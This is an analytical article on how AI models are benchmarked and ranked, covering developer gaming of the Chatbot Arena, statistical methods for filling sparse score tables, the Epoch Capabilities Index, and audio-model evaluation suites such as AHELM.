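| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract), while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers can overfit models to the Arena, improving their performance on its prompts without making them better in general.

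LMArena points out that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and no human votes, so the 112% gain wasn't measured on the Arena itself. The comparison with MMLU is also weaker than it looks, because training on real conversations may improve a model's answers to people's questions everywhere, and a multiple-choice exam wouldn't detect that. Open-ended questions from people who had never visited the Arena would have been a better test. Still, the experiment is good evidence that Arena conversations help on Arena-like prompts, and developers with more private trials collect more of those conversations.

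### Models that disappeared

By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models were taking part in almost no comparisons, although the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of closed models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models.

Retiring a model can distort the ratings of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the first kind more common early on and the second more common later. Model B beat Model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When they retired D halfway through, B kept its early wins and had no matches against D in the later period, when more of the tasks favored D. B's rating ended up too high and D's too low, and the other two models' ratings also changed.

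Bradley-Terry ratings also require a chain of opponents linking every pair of models. If retiring models splits the rest into groups that never face each other, the votes can't show how the groups compare. The paper demonstrates this with seven imaginary models but doesn't show that the real Arena ever split this way.

The non-English share of users' prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so the first problem is realistic, although nobody has measured its effect on the actual rankings. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly but didn't address the argument about ratings.

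### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

For the launch, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on the leaderboard, but the version that people could download was different. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, the Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

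The Arena's operators also said that Meta's reading of the rules didn't match what they expected from developers. They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model, added the downloadable version to the Arena, and promised to change their policies.

The difference between the experimental model and the downloadable one is a more serious problem than the luck involved in picking the best of 27. New votes would have corrected a lucky rating, but the experimental model's rating still wouldn't have applied to the downloadable model. Meta partly disclosed the difference by putting "Experimental" in the name, but few readers would take that to mean they couldn't get the model.

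Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, discussed the launch in a *Financial Times* interview in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

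This is unusually direct evidence of selective reporting, from a senior member of the company. It suggests the problem went beyond the Arena, since a reader who saw the launch scores together would have credited one model with results from several. LeCun was leaving to found a competing company and may have had reasons to be harsh, but his remark fits what the Arena had already established about Maverick. LeCun doesn't mention the 27 private models in the published quotations, so they don't show whether Meta chose the one with the luckiest score.

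### Which rules the Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score permanently | Not adopted. The developer gets the results privately and can withdraw a model during the test |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. Developers can test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
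| Retire the same share of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones can appear more often |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

The Arena also made two changes of its own, the first of which was a warning label. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a broader rule, introduced that September, under which any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released is marked "preliminary" until it has enough new votes.

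How well this works depends on whether the Arena discards the votes from private testing, which the policy doesn't specify. Hays and colleagues point out that private testing gives no advantage from luck if the public rating uses only votes cast after the release. If the Arena instead pools 3,000 private votes with 2,000 new ones, the expected advantage from luck for the best of 27 equally good variants falls from 13 points to about 8.

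A model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a rating, though the policy says that most get more. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would score 22 points too high.

The second change responds directly to cases like Maverick. A developer can now get a score up to two weeks before a model's public release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, the Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This addresses the worst part of the Llama 4 episode, but only if someone notices that the versions differ.

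The policy also says that the Arena adjusts its ratings for how often each model appears, so that unequal exposure doesn't bias them. This should help with the uneven sampling of 2025, but it can't supply the votes that a retired model never received on newer kinds of prompt. The Arena also still shares conversations from private trials with the developers who run them.

There is a reasonable case for not publishing every private score. Developers might stop testing early versions if each failure became public, and users would then lose some influence over what gets released. But the Arena could publish the number of variants tested before each release without revealing their scores. Singh and colleagues also asked for this, and it would let readers estimate for themselves how much luck contributed to a published score.

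### Gaming after Llama 4

Later studies have found that the ratings can still be gamed. Hays and colleagues treated the Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the true ones, simulated new votes, and added copies of existing models to the public leaderboard. With one extra copy, some models gained seven or more places. The gains were larger on leaderboards such as coding, which had 30 or fewer votes for each pair of models.

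Hays and colleagues propose a simple defence: each developer ranks its own models in advance, and no model can get a higher rating than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model and ranks the first one higher. If the first scores 1190 and the second 1210, the second drops to 1190. The developer's best result is always that of the copy it ranked first, so it gains nothing by submitting another. Because developers may not know which of their models is better, Hays and colleagues also describe a version that ignores the developer's ranking once the votes clearly favour one model. The Arena's policy includes neither version.

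Outsiders can also interfere with the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) cites work in which a few hundred fake votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the rankings. According to Messing, removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model comes first. This sensitivity is more a sign of how close the top models are than of cheating, and a lead of a few points means little in any case.

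These studies measure how much someone could gain by gaming the Arena, and neither Hays and colleagues nor Messing identifies a developer that did so after Llama 4. That isn't very reassuring, because scores from private tests still aren't public. Researchers could repeat the 2025 crawl and count the code names, but they couldn't see which variants scored badly.

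## Ranking models when most scores are missing

Model A scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one. Model B would score 85% and 40%, but its developer reports only the easy test. Averaging the reported scores puts B ahead of A by 85 to 70, although B is worse on both tests.

The same thing happens whether B's developer hid its score on the hard test or never ran the test. Comparing the two models only on the test they share gives the right order, but developers highlighted so few of the same tests in 2025 that many pairs of models would have none in common. The alternative is to use other models' results to estimate how hard each test is, and then estimate how able a model must be to score 85% on the easy one.

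### Response curves

Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, fits a response curve to each benchmark. The curve gives the score to expect from a model of any given ability:

expected score = Φ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which controls how steeply scores rise with ability. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The idea comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It also resembles an Arena rating, except that the model faces a benchmark instead of another model.

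Suppose we have already fitted the two curves to the results of many other models. Both tests have a discrimination of 1, and the difficulty is −1.28 for the easy test and 0 for the hard one.

| | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 90% (reported) | 50% (reported) |
| Model B | −0.25 | 85% (reported) | 40% (predicted) |

Both of A's scores put its ability at 0. B's 85% puts its ability at about −0.25, and a model with that ability should get 40% on the hard test. The method ranks B below A without anyone having seen B's missing score. (These numbers fit the curves exactly, while real scores scatter around them.)

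The curves and abilities are both unknown at the start, so Lin's program alternates between estimating one and the other. It first estimates each model's ability from its average percentile on the benchmarks for which it has scores. Then, in each of six rounds, it fits each benchmark's curve to the current ability estimates and moves each model to the ability that best matches its scores. The program ignores missing scores and gives less weight to scores very far from their curve.

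Scores near the top of a test give an imprecise estimate of ability. On the easy test, the difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to 0.27 units of ability, more than the gap between A and B. Around 50%, one percentage point corresponds to 0.025 units. If a developer reports only tests on which its model scores near 100%, a few lucky answers can move the model a long way up the ranking.

### A score table that is 90% empty

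Lin tested the method on WildScores, a table of 5,371 developer-reported scores covering 148 benchmarks and 354 configurations (models with particular settings). Only 10.3% of its cells are filled. Lin also used a table from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which runs the tests itself. This second table covers 14 benchmarks and 605 configurations, and 64% of its cells are filled.

Even the 10.3% figure overstates how completely scores are reported, because Lin first dropped benchmarks with fewer than 15 configurations and then configurations with fewer than five scores. Those rules would have excluded LLM Stats' page for MELD and most of the robot-control models that Choi and colleagues counted.

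The 148 benchmarks include the validation set of MMMU and other visual tests such as MMStar, but Lin doesn't count how many are multimodal. None of the 14 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis tests audio or video.

To check the fitted abilities, Lin hid a benchmark along with its close relatives, fitted the curves to the rest, and compared the resulting order of models with their order on the hidden benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Lin did this once with ten well-known benchmarks and once with everything available:

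| Benchmarks used in the fit | Models with at least 3 of the 10 scores | Models with at least 1 of the 10 scores |
|---|---|---|
| The ten | 0.804 | 0.765 |
| All available | 0.839 | 0.802 |
| Gain | 0.035 | 0.036 |

The gain is modest but statistically significant, so the scattered scores on obscure benchmarks do contain useful information.

A much simpler method works nearly as well as fitting S-shaped response curves. It standardises each score, by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its spread, and then averages the results. Like curve fitting, this compares each model with others that took the same test. Its weakness is that if scores on a hard test are reported only for strong models, a respectable score there looks poor. With all benchmarks included, response curves beat this method by 0.013 for the first group of models and 0.034 for the second, and neither difference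 is significant once Lin corrects for the number of comparisons. Fitting a straight line to each benchmark did slightly better than both methods.

Differences in procedure did more damage. Lin identified 38 benchmarks with unclear versions or settings, such as LiveCodeBench results that didn't specify which months' problems they covered. Removing them eliminated a third of the scores, yet the correlation on 66 hidden benchmarks rose from 0.794 to 0.815. With the ten well-known benchmarks, only five of which remained, it rose from 0.743 to 0.791. The advantage of using all the benchmarks shrank to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant after correction. The removal also changed the mix of subjects, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, but it suggests that a score with an unknown procedure can be worse than a missing score.

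Small differences in fitted ability are also weak evidence that one model is better than another. Lin tested how often the fit predicted which of two recent models, ranked within three places of each other, would win on a hidden benchmark. Using eight other benchmarks, the fit was right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why near-duplicates get less weight

Some benchmarks measure almost the same thing. MMStar, a set of questions about images, takes 345 of its 1,500 items from MathVista, a test of visual mathematics. According to Lin, the OpenVLM Leaderboard averages eight benchmarks that include both, so one question about a timetable counts twice. A developer whose model is good at a certain kind of task could also raise the model's average by reporting five versions of the same test of that task.

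Lin therefore gives similar benchmarks less weight. A language model turns each benchmark's written description into a vector, and the angle *d* between two vectors measures how different the benchmarks are:

weight of benchmark *i* = 1 / Σ exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

The sum runs over all benchmarks, including *i* itself, and *h* sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. A benchmark unlike any other has a weight of about 1, while two identical ones get ½ each. RULER, a test of finding information in long documents, appears in WildScores at six document lengths. These six entries get a combined weight of about 2.6 instead of 6.

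RULER also illustrates a possible drawback of this. Apertus-8B-Instruct scores 91% on the shortest documents and 61% on the second longest, so the six versions don't measure quite the same thing, despite their similar descriptions.

As a test, Lin added four exact copies of a benchmark to the table, refitted everything and recorded how far the models moved in the ranking. The results are averages over eight benchmarks, except in the last column:

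| Method | Average movement (places) | Largest movement of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 5.9 | 127 |
| Response curves, equal weights | 1.9 | 73 |
| Response curves, less weight for near-duplicates | 0.6 | 44 |

Exact copies of a benchmark contain no new information, so under an ideal method, adding them wouldn't change any model's rank. The weighting clearly helps with this. It doesn't measurably change how well the fit predicts hidden benchmarks, but it is useful because it stops developers and benchmark makers from changing a ranking by padding the list of benchmarks.

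Missing scores can undo this benefit. When only a quarter of the models with the original score also had the copies, the weighting moved models slightly more than equal weights did (0.76 places against 0.68). Five identical listings each get a weight of one fifth, so a model that reports all five gets a total weight of one for that skill, while a model that reports only the original gets one fifth. Overlap this low is common in WildScores, where typically only 36% of the models that report a benchmark also report the one most like it.

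Lin solves this by calculating the weights separately for each model, counting only the benchmarks it reports. With a quarter of the scores available, movement in the rankings fell to 0.15 places, and the new version beat equal weights in all 88 variations of the test.

### When the poor scores are the missing ones

Model B's missing score of 40% did not distort the ranking because it was exactly what B's ability predicted. The method can account for a low score on a hard test. The ranking is distorted when a developer leaves out results that are lower than the model's ability predicts.

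Suppose B's developer runs four easy tests, all with the same curve as before. B should get 85% on each, but real scores scatter, and it gets 91%, 87%, 83% and 79%. Its fitted ability depends on which of these the developer publishes:

| Published results | Average | Fitted ability | Predicted score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 85% | −0.25 | 40% |
| The best two | 89% | −0.06 | 48% |
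| Only the best | 91% | +0.06 | 52% |

When only B's score of 91% is published, the method moves B above A, whose ability is 0. It also predicts that B would score 52% on the hard test, but B would actually score 40%.

Collecting more scores doesn't remove the bias from selective reporting. Random errors usually average out because high scores offset low ones, but here the developer has removed the low ones. If scores are normally distributed around their predictions with standard deviation *s*, and the developer publishes only the scores above their predictions, the published scores will be too high by 0.8*s* on average, whether there are ten tests or a hundred.

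If every developer did this to the same degree, the models' ranking might stay the same. All the published scores on a test would be too high, so the test would look easier than it is, and the fit would partly correct for the inflation. A developer that publishes everything is at a disadvantage when its competitors don't.

The published scores alone can't reveal the problem, and Lin acknowledges that the unreported results in WildScores may differ systematically from the reported ones.

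A controlled test needs data with hardly any gaps. Lin used BIG-bench, an older collection of mostly text tasks, with 30 configurations, 143 tasks and 99.6% of the scores. Lin then deleted scores in different ways and measured how well the fit still predicted hidden tasks:

| Scores kept | Correlation, 25% kept | Places moved, 25% kept | Correlation, 75% kept | Places moved, 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
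| At random | 0.174 | 3.7 | 0.206 | 1.3 |
| Mostly high ones | 0.112 | 5.0 | 0.148 | 3.4 |
| Mostly low ones | 0.074 | 6.6 | 0.188 | 2.9 |

Keeping three quarters of the scores, with a preference for high ones, gave worse predictions than keeping a random quarter. Each figure averages only three random draws, so its exact size is uncertain, but selective deletion did worse than random deletion in every case. Near-duplicate weighting did not reduce the losses, which were similar with equal weights.

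In this experiment, a "high" score is one that is high compared with other models' scores on the same task, so the weakest models lost most of their scores. A developer choosing which of its own model's results to report would produce a different pattern, closer to the example of Model B, and Lin didn't test that pattern.

Lin also copied the actual pattern of missing scores from WildScores onto BIG-bench, removing scores without regard to their values. The correlation fell from 0.230 to 0.084. Gaps this large therefore greatly reduce the correlation even if no developer hides a poor result, and any cherry-picking would do further harm.

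### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on the same idea as Lin's method, but it depends much less on developers' own reports. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version, which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is a coverage of 19.5%. Its curve is logistic, almost the same shape as Lin's:

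expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that level but worse for those far from it. Each model gets a 90% interval. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing, which excludes models whose only results are in the flat parts of the curves.

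Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results and that relying on these alone could bias the index. The main defence is to use sources that publish results whether or not they are flattering. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with index values for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Those 14 are mostly old text tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, so cherry-picking probably affects the index values of older models more than newer ones.

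Filling in the scores that developers would rather not report addresses selective reporting better than any adjustment to the formula. It doesn't stop developers from tuning their models for well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail closed ones.

The index also has a small best-of-*n* problem. When a model has several results on a benchmark, for instance at different thinking levels, Epoch AI uses the highest because it wants to measure each model's best performance.

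The original version also had no protection against near-duplicate benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty would effectively double its weight.

A more basic limitation for multimodal models is that the index contains few multimodal tests. At least four of the 59 benchmarks use images: GeoBench, VPCT (a test of visual physics) and two versions of OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer. The list doesn't include MMMU, MMAU or MELD. Audio is marginal in other collections too. The *benchpress score matrix* lists two audio benchmarks, CoVoST2 and FLEURS, but marks both as outside the table analysed in the accompanying paper.

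### What one number hides

A single ability value treats a model as equally good at everything, apart from random scatter. This works fairly well for the tests in the ECI, where the fit explains on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the errors follow a pattern. On GeoBench, Gemini models do better than their overall capability predicts and several Claude models do worse, while some of the errors on the coding test SWE-bench Verified are in the opposite direction. Ho and colleagues, two of whom work at Google DeepMind, call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. They also cite Burnham, of Epoch AI like the ECI itself, who found a second dimension in much the same data and named it "Claudiness". Models at one end of it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

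The distortion could be much larger for an omni-modal model. On tests with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a Model C with an ability of 0.5 on images and −0.5 on audio scores 69% on images and 31% on audio. Model A, with an ability of 0 on both, scores 50% on each.

In the survey by Li, Shao and colleagues, recent peer-reviewed benchmarks with images outnumber those with audio by nine to one. If C's developer runs and reports ten tests in that proportion, C averages 65% and gets a fitted ability of 0.39. This ranks C well above A, and the method predicts that C will get 65% on the next audio test, more than double its real score. Someone choosing a model for a voice assistant would pick the wrong one, even though no developer has hidden anything. With equal numbers of image and audio tests, C and A would tie.

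The robust part of Lin's method could make this slightly worse, since it may give less weight to the lone audio score, which lies far from the curve and looks like an outlier. Giving less weight to near-duplicates wouldn't restore the balance either, because that applies to benchmarks with almost identical descriptions, and a chart-reading test and a photo-location test have very different ones. With this weighting, the 148 benchmarks in WildScores still count as about 104.

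An obvious improvement is to fit a separate ability for each domain. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI has domain-specific versions for software engineering and mathematics, and the same could be done for images and audio if enough models had enough scores. Lin offers a compromise that needs fewer scores. For a given task, it starts from the model's general ability and adds an adjustment:

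adjusted score = *θ* + *r* × *P*/(*P* + 1)

*r* is the model's actual score minus its predicted score, in standardised units, averaged over similar benchmarks. *P* is the amount of relevant evidence. One closely matching benchmark gives a *P* of about 1 and half the full adjustment. On WildScores, the adjustment raised the correlation with hidden benchmarks only from 0.817 to 0.823. For Model C, a single audio result would lower its predicted audio score, though not far enough. If the developer had left that result out, *P* would be 0 and the prediction would again be C's general ability, based entirely on images.

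*ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single ability value with a long list of numbers learned for each model and dataset, so it can represent a model that is good with images and bad with sound. Its data consist of 1.62 million results for 47,000 models on 9,600 datasets, which cover at most 0.4% of the possible model-dataset pairs. It learns only from comparisons between models on the same dataset, task and metric. It also uses each model's name, size, family and description, so it can rank a new model that has no results.

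That is useful to someone who has thousands of models to choose from and time to test five. It has a drawback for comparing developers, because a new model's predicted rank depends largely on how related models performed. The training data also mix results from models fine-tuned for a task with results from models not trained on it, and they include only results that someone chose to publish. If developers rarely publish poor audio results, ModelLens will predict that their models are good at audio.

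## AHELM: running the same tests on every model

When a developer withholds a score, anyone with access to the model can run the test, though no formula can recover the original score. *AHELM* runs the tests for audio-language models, which take in sound and text and reply in text. Researchers at Stanford University, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Hitachi posted it on 29 August 2025. They tested 14 models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, along with the three pipelines that answer from a transcript.

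AHELM's results cover ten "aspects" of performance. Its table of earlier work shows published results for only 18 of the 140 combinations of model and aspect (13%), and AHELM filled in the rest. Before that, most of the Google and OpenAI models had a result only for multilinguality.

### The procedure

AHELM combines 14 existing datasets with two new ones. PARADE has 938 short clips, with questions such as whether the person saying "Can you hand me that keyboard?" is a programmer or a typist. The correct answer is always "unclear". CoRe-Bench has 2,290 questions about invented conversations, such as what the first speaker's favourite music is. GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each conversation, and the other model checked that the question had an answer.

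In AHELM, a scenario is the use of a dataset for a particular task. Every system answered 39,538 items across the scenarios, with the same prompts, temperature of 0 and single try as on MELD. The prompts were "zero-shot" (they contained no worked examples), and replies were limited to 200 tokens (words or parts of words).

Multiple-choice answers have to match the correct option. For transcription, the score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if a model adds enough words.

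GPT-4o grades open-ended answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 197 answers, it gave the same grade as a human 50.8% of the time and came within one point 83.8% of the time. GPT-4o also writes the pipelines' answers, so any preference for its own style would raise their scores.

The team published every prompt, reply and score, so outsiders can score the same replies by different rules.

### The mean win rate

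Averaging a word error rate with a grade out of five would make no sense, so AHELM ranks systems by how many others they beat. With *N* systems and *T* tests:

mean win rate = (1/*T*) × Σ (systems beaten on the test) / (*N* − 1)

Here is the calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro on audio perception, where it had 16 rivals:

| Test | Place | Systems beaten | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing sounds (AudioCaps) | 3 | 14 | 0.875 |
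| Telling speakers apart (VoxCeleb2) | 2 | 15 | 0.938 |
| Recognising coughs and laughs (VocalSound) | 2 | 15 | 0.938 |
| Transcribing audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 1 | 16 | 1.000 |
| Mean | | | 0.938 |

A win rate depends on which rivals are in the table, and nine of the 17 systems are versions of Gemini. This matters a great deal for emotion detection, which has two tests, MELD and the sarcasm test MUStARD. The second column below recalculates the win rates without the Gemini models:

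| System | All 17 systems | Without Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio (December 2024) | 0.656 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe + GPT-4o | 0.609 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 0.469 | 0.571 |

GPT-4o Audio beats GPT-4o mini Audio on MELD and loses to it on MUStARD, so the two tie head to head. But eight Gemini models fall between them on MELD and only two do on MUStARD, which puts GPT-4o Audio joint second and GPT-4o mini Audio twelfth. Without the Gemini models, seven of the remaining eight systems tie exactly.

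The win rate also doesn't measure the size of a lead. On PARADE, the first and fourth systems score 85.8% and 85.7%, but their win rates differ by 0.19. On the safety test, GPT-4o mini Audio refuses 96.7% of harmful spoken requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuses 53.3%, but their win rates differ by 0.06. The underlying scores are therefore important when choosing a model.

### Overall results

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first overall, with a mean win rate of 0.803. The pipeline combining GPT-4o mini Transcribe and GPT-4o ranks sixth, ahead of nine of the 14 audio models.

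| Aspect | Example of a task | First place | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio perception | Transcribe an audiobook | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st | 9th |
| Knowledge | Name a musical instrument | Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 2nd | 15th |
| Reasoning | Infer a speaker's tastes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st | Joint 12th |
| Emotion detection | Spot sarcasm | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st | Joint 2nd |
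| Bias | Decline to guess a speaker's job | A pipeline | 12th | 1st |
| Fairness | Transcribe men and women equally well | No ranking | | |
| Multilinguality | Translate spoken Spanish | A pipeline | 3rd | 1st |
| Robustness | Transcribe speech over noise | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st | 2nd |
| Toxicity | Recognise abusive speech | GPT-4o mini Audio | 13th | 8th |
| Safety | Refuse a harmful request | GPT-4o Audio | 7th | Joint 2nd |

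The paper credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with five first places, including one for multilinguality, but its own results rank the model third in multilinguality. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best scores on two of the three multilingual tests. On the third, it has the lowest error rate of any system in five of seven languages, but its 111% error rate in Italian drops it to 14th on that test. It must have added a lot of text that wasn't in the Italian recordings, and anyone can look up its replies to see what it added.

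The pipelines do well partly because many of the tasks are about speech, where a good transcript contains most of what a model needs. But they take the last three places on knowledge, where the tasks are largely about music. Their good results on bias are less impressive, because GPT-4o receives a transcript instead of the voice and so can't stereotype the speaker by sex.

The fairness results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract singles out Gemini 2.5 Pro for unequal treatment of men and women, based on one of the three tests run on that model. But AHELM ran 51 such tests across the 17 systems and flagged every result with *p* below 0.1. It flagged nine results, when chance alone would produce about five.

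### Is one procedure fair to every model?

Qwen2-Audio-Instruct scores 24% on a yes-or-no test of whether two clips have the same speaker. Guessing would score about 50%, so many of its replies probably didn't match either option. The same model ranks first for knowledge, so it can clearly process audio.

A company building a voice assistant may need a model that follows instructions, so badly formatted answers are worth measuring, but they should not count as failures to understand the audio. Reporting a strict score that requires the right format and a lenient score that ignores formatting would separate the two problems. The published responses are enough to calculate both scores.

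The choice of prompt also matters, and the best prompt for a single model can vary by test. In *AU-Harness*, Nguyen, Surapaneni and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni spoken versions of text tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 46.4% when it answered the recording directly and 63.3% with a two-step prompt. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the two-step prompt lowered its score from 80.4% to 71.2%.

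Letting each developer choose its own prompts would favour whichever tried the most prompts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using several documented sets of prompts instead. That seems right to me, though it multiplies the number of test runs.

Some models also behave in ways that help on one test and hurt on another. GPT-4o Audio often avoids giving a definite answer, which helps on PARADE, where "unclear" is always correct. But on CoRe-Bench it labels about two thirds of the questions unanswerable, when only 9% are.

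A metric can be unsuitable too. In Thai, the lowest word error rate of any system is 66%, and several exceed 200%. Thai writers don't normally put spaces between words, so the number of wrong words depends heavily on how the software splits the text. The same rule applied to every system, but the scores may be a poor measure of how well any of them understands Thai.

### How one setting can ruin a rerun

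Choi and colleagues, who counted the published results for robot-control models, also built an evaluation harness called vla-eval and tried to reproduce 11 published scores with it. They found that single settings, often missing from the papers, could make a good model look useless:

| Setting | Model and test | Right setting | Wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the robot's readings of its own position | X-VLA on LIBERO | 97.8% | 42% |
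| Method of converting rotations | OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Long | 95% | 56% |
| Method of converting rotations | OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal | 97% | 83% |
| Position of the robot's hand included in the input | GR00T on SimplerEnv | 30–55% | 0% |

In another case, the harness could read the model's output as a change in position when it was a position, or the reverse. Both are lists of seven numbers, so the mistake isn't visible in the data, and the robot drifts off and scores 0%. The team found these problems only by comparing intermediate values with those from the developers' own code.

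Once they had fixed the settings, most reruns came close to the published scores. Nine of the 11 scores are success rates, and seven of those were within 2.1 points of the published figure. The other two, both on SimplerEnv, were six and eight points lower. SimplerEnv has few trials, so chance may explain part of those gaps. Ten of the 11 reruns scored below the published figure, perhaps because some settings still differed or because developers had published one of their better runs.

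The developer's score for X-VLA was correct, but the paper had left out a detail that nobody could guess. An outsider who got 42% could easily have accused the developer of inflating the score. With shared software, when one team finds such a mistake, everyone else gets the correction. However, a mistake nobody has noticed affects everyone's results.

Robot-control models are unusually fragile in this way because they exchange raw numbers with a simulator. I don't expect 55-point swings to be common among chatbots, but the 24% for Qwen2-Audio-Instruct suggests that large swings happen.

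### Other toolkits and who runs them

Several groups maintain toolkits that let other researchers run the same tests on every model, as AHELM did. The speeds in the table come from Nguyen and colleagues, who timed each toolkit on 500 MELD clips.

| Toolkit | Maker | Main problem it addresses | Clips per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| lmms-eval | LMMs-Lab and Nanyang Technological University | Every developer has its own test scripts | 1.63 |
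| Kimi-Audio toolkit | Moonshot | Testers calculate audio scores differently | 0.63 |
| AU-Harness | ServiceNow and the University of Texas at Austin | Tests are slow and cover only single questions | 3.32 |
| HELM, with AHELM's tests | Stanford | Models lack results on many aspects | 0.62 |

lmms-eval began with images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LMMs-Eval*, point out that some testers read the model's written answer, while others check which option the model considers most probable. They don't think either method is best, but a comparison has to use one of them throughout. Their software gives every model the same data, keeps the conversation format it was trained on, and logs the settings and replies.

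Running the same tests on every model can still produce odd results. In a table of 21 models from Zhang and colleagues, Qwen-VL-Chat scores 1.7% on RealworldQA, a test about everyday photographs, while the others score between 25.5% and 73.8%. The format of its answers is again the likely cause, because it reads charts better than several of those models.

Moonshot's toolkit standardizes how word error rates are calculated, since different rules for punctuation or spelling can change the count. It also uses GPT-4o mini to judge open-ended answers and gives testers a standard way to share prompts and settings. Moonshot used the toolkit to compare its own model, Kimi-Audio, with competing models, which is a conflict of interest, but the code is public, so competitors can check it.

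AU-Harness runs many requests at once. At the speeds in the table, it processes the 500 clips in about two and a half minutes, compared with 13 for HELM. It can also test multi-turn conversations, and a tester can change the prompt, metric or judge in a settings file without writing new code.

Other toolkits include *UltraEval-Audio* (2026), which supports 24 models and 36 benchmarks and adds two tests in Chinese. Scores from the same toolkit are comparable with each other, but not necessarily with scores from another toolkit. HELM and Moonshot's software produced MELD scores for Qwen2.5-Omni within a point of each other, which is encouraging, but this is only one comparison.

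### Thirty configurations on one test

In November 2026, Xin, Wang and colleagues at Renmin University and Tencent used lmms-eval to test 30 configurations of omni-modal models for *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* They generated 1,000 videos of people talking in everyday scenes. A model has to help if someone is asking it for something, and otherwise reply only with a marker for silence.

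OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judges whether each reply is in the right language (*L*), addresses the right request (*I*) and gives help that fits the scene (*C*). Each is 1 or 0:

score = *L* × *I* × (1 + *C*)/2

A reply in the right language to the right request therefore gets half a point, even if the help is useless. When the model should stay silent, it gets a full point for outputting the exact marker and nothing for any other output.

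Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 59.6. It addressed the right request 74.4% of the time but gave suitable help only 42.6% of the time. The best open-weight model, Meta's Muse Spark Open, scored 52.4. Five of the 30 configurations scored below 11.3, the score a program would get by never speaking.

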